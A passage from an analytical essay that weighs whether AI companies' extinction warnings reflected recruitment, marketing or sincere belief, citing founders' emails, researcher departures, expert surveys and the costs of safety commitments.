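The laws that legislators passed are better evidence of influence. Some of the experts in Wei's interviews worried that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments would in effect set the agenda for regulation. Roughly this happened in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risk. Legislators controlled by the industry might have passed such a law, but so might independent legislators who had concluded that nobody yet knew which precautions worked.

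## Whether recruitment, marketing or sincere belief explains the change

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its founding as a nonprofit. A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026). By then the case had made public several years of private emails in which the founders discussed both their fear of AI and how to hire people. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages up to 2018. The collection has gaps because each side published what helped its case, but the founders wrote the emails years before anyone sued, so they were very unlikely to be writing for a jury.

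### What the founders wrote about hiring

In May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He expected many of the fifty or so best researchers to join. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that Musk's public support would help with recruiting.

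Hiring became the main purpose of OpenAI's launch announcement. Brockman wanted it to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk also wanted the public to root for OpenAI, but two weeks later he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low and said he hoped the goal and the nonprofit structure would matter more to the best people.

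OpenAI's founders did not use fear to recruit. Their launch post mentioned danger in only half a sentence and mainly promised a laboratory that would work for everyone. Musk wanted a name that "doesn't sound too ominous" and did not suggest replacing humans, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

The mission made up for some of the difference in pay, but the founders evidently didn't trust it to keep people by itself. On launch day, Altman reported that recruits were saying DeepMind's counteroffers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. Brockman later noted that Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, had received a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus a share in Y Combinator's investments. That salary included a $100,000 rise that OpenAI gave the day after the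 launch to hold off its rivals.

Openness also helped with hiring. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk the blog post "Should AI Be Open?" and warned him that giving AI away could be dangerous. Sutskever replied to Musk that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI told the public that it might one day keep dangerous technology private, but not that openness was partly a way to hire.

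In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he proposed remaining a nonprofit, giving officials advice they could trust, and working harder on the control problem, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also wanted to show that OpenAI would not destroy the world to win a race. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published the charter in which it promised to help a rival that was close to AGI. Brockman's email supports two explanations of that promise, since he described the same policy as both a way to avoid catastrophe and a competitive advantage.

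### Why researchers joined and left

Some people joined OpenAI because they feared AI, and later left for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, joined in 2022. The Decoder quotes him as saying he had "substantial hope" that the company would become more responsible as it approached AGI. He gradually lost trust in its leaders and quit in April 2024.

The founders of Anthropic had made a similar break in 2020 and 2021. Dario Amodei has said that after working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, his group at OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving as developers added computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe. The Associated Press article *Gambling with our lives* (Fortune, 2026) observes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since. That image helps it hire, but the founders had left secure jobs before they had a company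 to promote.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo estimated that summer that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described those who had left as "individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

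Several of the best-known safety researchers moved to Anthropic, including Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers overall were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic kept 80% of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

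These figures fit the idea that a reputation for safety attracts staff, but they would also fit a young company whose shares are rising in value. DeepMind's retention rate of 78% was almost as high as Anthropic's, so a company could keep its staff without talking about extinction more often than DeepMind did.

There were few safety specialists, and companies that warned of catastrophe mainly to hire them might have employed more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and 600 in 2025. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reckoned that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But a warning can also attract people to other jobs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the companies were racing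 recklessly, had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared it would have to.

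### Whether danger sells

In 2026, sceptics quoted by the Associated Press repeated an older suspicion that AI companies warn about their products to make them "seem all-powerful". Customers can't easily measure what a model can do, so they may treat its maker's fear as a sign of its power, and news coverage of the warning is free publicity for the company.

Claims that AI would soon be powerful attracted investors. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite" to invest. He did not say that danger was part of the appeal. When OpenAI offered shares in its for-profit arm later that year, it warned investors that money might have an uncertain role after AGI, which was also a boast about what the company might build. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, called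 the arrangement "pretty plain vanilla" and doubted that it matched the talk of a noble cause.

These emails can't show whether warnings won customers, because OpenAI had no commercial product when the founders wrote them. A direct test would be to offer business customers the same model with and without a warning about extinction, and compare what they were willing to pay. Sales by other companies are only a rough comparison. Microsoft and Nvidia sold a lot of AI software and hardware while their chief executives played down the danger, so a company can clearly sell AI without such warnings. Anthropic was much less well known and may have gained more from the attention that warnings attract.

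OpenAI's communications staff seem to have wanted less talk of danger in 2024, which suggests they did not think it was good advertising. Kokotajlo told Goldman that communications staff and lobbyists had increasing influence over what the company's researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and he described a "chilling effect". This is the account of one critic who had left the company, and it may not be accurate.

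Amodei also seems to have found the subject awkward. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words on the good that AI could do. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* describes it as partly a response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks that by then companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever did. Altman's tone had softened too. The companies might have used alarm to get noticed, then dropped it once they had large customers to reassure. They might also have softened their tone because they feared regulation, which is Lovely's explanation.

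Marketing is a poor explanation for some later warnings. A company might want buyers to think its model is dangerously capable, but it would also want them to think it had the model under control. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with him and added that the company, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

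### What leaders said in private

OpenAI's leaders had expressed alarm privately years before 2023, so what changed on extinction by then was mostly their candour. Brockman's remark about everyone dying came five and a half years before OpenAI wrote of human extinction on its website. In late 2015, Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and bylaws requiring the board's consent for any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". The launch post mentioned neither proposal.

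The founders' forecasts did change. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build human-level AI because the field lacked "key ideas". Brockman likewise cautioned the Senate against hype that November. By July 2017 Sutskever thought that enough computing power for AGI might be available in as little as four years, and that researchers would need another two to four years to find the right algorithm. A year later, Brockman told the House that nobody should be too confident in either direction. The founders therefore changed their private forecast first and their public one later, more cautiously.

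Many of the staff shared these expectations before OpenAI had a model that impressed the public. In February 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them predicted it would come within 15 years. She also described an internal document that called for OpenAI to win the research community's support, so that governments would treat it as the most trusted source on AGI. OpenAI could therefore have sincerely believed its forecast while also planning to benefit from its credibility.

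Private emails, like public statements, are written for an audience. Musk feared AI, paid most of OpenAI's early costs and had just told Brockman that the laboratory was on "a path of certain failure", so Brockman had good reason to answer in terms that Musk would like.

A September 2017 email from Brockman and Sutskever to Musk is harder to explain as flattery. They told him that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they were trying to avoid a dictatorship. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to stay. They had risked losing their main donor over a fear about AGI, but they were also negotiating over their own shares and power, and they admitted in the same email that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions.

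Brockman was blunter in private notes from that month, asking himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) quotes the line from a judge's order. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the notes and says that they read very differently in context. Even at face value, the line shows only that Brockman wanted to be rich, and he could have feared AGI as well.

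Karen Hao's later book, *Empire of AI*, cites people who were present when Sutskever told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book at all. According to Fortune (2025), Sutskever thought scientists would need protection because governments would want the technology so badly. The story is evidence that he expected AGI to be enormously powerful. It is weaker evidence that he feared losing control of it, though he also signed the extinction statement in 2023.

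A company's public statements may also leave out what its founders believe. According to Lovely, several people have independently reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page thought AI might replace humanity and dismissed attempts to prevent this as "speciesist". Google said nothing like this publicly. If the reports are right, reassuring statements from a company are no more reliable than alarming ones as evidence of its founders' views.

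### New capabilities and outside opinion

OpenAI did not talk publicly about safety more each time its models advanced. GPT-3, announced in 2020, could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples, yet OpenAI used the word "safety" and its variants far less often that year than in 2019. GPT-3 had a larger effect inside the company, where it helped persuade Amodei's group that progress would continue. The group left within months.

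The starkest warnings came in the months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. But OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, so its leaders had known roughly what it could do for more than half a year. Between those dates, ChatGPT had given them a mass audience. This suggests that their warnings about extinction followed the rise in public attention to AI more closely than they followed any new knowledge of their own.

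Outsiders had no product to sell, so their views help test whether marketing explains the change. Geoffrey Hinton is only a partial example because he had worked for Google for a decade. In 2023 he abandoned his estimate that machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, partly because many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which human brains can't do. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

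Yoshua Bengio had stayed at the University of Montreal, although he had also co-founded an AI start-up that was sold in 2020. He told the Senate in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or decades. Neither man needed to sell a chatbot, so their changes of mind make it more believable that executives changed theirs, although Yann LeCun saw the same models and did not change his.

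Surveys show how far other researchers' views moved. In 2016, the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was, such as human extinction.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of such machines by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
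|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the expected date for powerful AI became about 13 years earlier. The companies' leaders were therefore not alone in thinking that powerful AI was closer. The median estimate of the risk of extinction stayed at 5%, so the rise in public warnings did not reflect a general rise in researchers' estimates of that risk. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and some who did worked for AI companies.

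### A subject becomes respectable

Another possible explanation is that executives who had long been worried spoke up in 2023 because they no longer risked sounding like cranks. Support for safety research, shown in the last column of the survey table, rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the forecasts hardly changed. Researchers seem to have become more comfortable with the subject before ChatGPT changed anyone's expectations about timing.

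Lichtenberg uses the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can safely express, to explain the reaction to Coxon in 2026. He argues that the claim that AI might cause extinction was mostly outside the window for years, but that the data-centre boom had since turned many voters against the industry and made them readier to listen. Leike's resignation post in 2024 and Coxon's made similar complaints, but Leike's had 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

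Lichtenberg also discusses availability cascades, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for what happens when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. Something similar may have happened in the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came within ten weeks of each other, and each well-known name may have made it easier for the next person to sign.

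This explanation fits Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who described other people's fears to the Senate in 2016 and warned of the danger himself in 2023. It fits OpenAI less well, because Altman wrote about extinction in 2015, when the subject was much less respectable, and OpenAI published its promise to treat the risks as existential a month before the pause letter. OpenAI helped to make the subject respectable, so it can't simply have been waiting for others to do it.

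### Who chose which company

Much of the difference between companies may come from who worked at them. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with powerful AI. Musk wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI was an existential threat, "action should follow belief". Musk gave OpenAI more than $31 million in 2016 and 2017. People who feared AI also had more reason than others to join OpenAI, and to leave for Anthropic if they lost faith in OpenAI.

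The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a later example. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he had worked since 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. His team there investigated a set of ideas that someone summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He was concerned about AI years before Anthropic hired him. Anthropic could recruit him because of a belief he already held, so in his case recruitment and sincere belief are compatible explanations.

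A company's public statements can also change because people join and leave, even if nobody changes their mind. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. If about 30 of the 770 worked on AGI safety, they made up nearly 4% of the staff. The 16 who remained made up less than 1% of the larger company. These figures come from slightly different dates, but a gap of a few months doesn't matter when the fall is this steep. The people who worried most about AGI had fewer colleagues who agreed with them while OpenAI's public language was becoming milder.

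Employees who stay at an AI company can come to believe what suits them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and staff incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. He was not surprised that each company concluded that its winning the race would be good for humanity. Even if executives sincerely believe this, money may have influenced their belief.

### What sincerity would cost

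An action is the strongest evidence of sincerity when an insincere company would have refused to take it. For example, an observer might start out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would sign a warning about extinction, a signature should raise the observer's confidence that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%. If 30% of sincere companies but only 3% of insincere ones would delay a product for six months, a delay should raise that confidence from 50% to about 91%. These percentages are invented, and the size of each increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on the rates themselves.

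The table ranks five acts by what they would cost an insincere company. The costs are for an imaginary company that owns computing power worth $1 billion and earns $100 million a month from its best product.

| Act | Cost to the insincere company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a one-sentence warning | Almost nothing | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in May 2023 |
| Promise to pause if tests show danger | Little, because it can rewrite the promise | Anthropic and OpenAI made such promises in 2023 and later weakened or dropped some |
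| Support a law that would bind it | Perhaps $20 million a year, if the law passes | Anthropic cautiously supported the amended SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill |
| Give a fifth of its computing power to safety research | $200 million | OpenAI promised this in July 2023 but reportedly did not deliver it |
| Hold back its best product for six months | $600 million, and perhaps its lead | Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, before it had any customers |

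OpenAI's promise of computing power would have been the clearest test of whether it sincerely believed its statements about risk. The company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the Superalignment team never received anything close to its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it, but it did not provide the computing power that would have made the promise convincing.

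Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is better evidence of sincere belief. The table's $600 million overstates what Anthropic gave up, though, because it had no sales to lose. OpenAI also waited about seven months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, and used part of that time for safety work. An insincere company might have done the same to make the product reliable enough to sell.

Some employees took larger risks in proportion to what they had. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. His stake is now worth about $7 billion, but he could not have counted on that in 2015. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon left Anthropic after four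 months, two months before he would have received his first shares, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would also benefit if warnings about AI worked as advertising.
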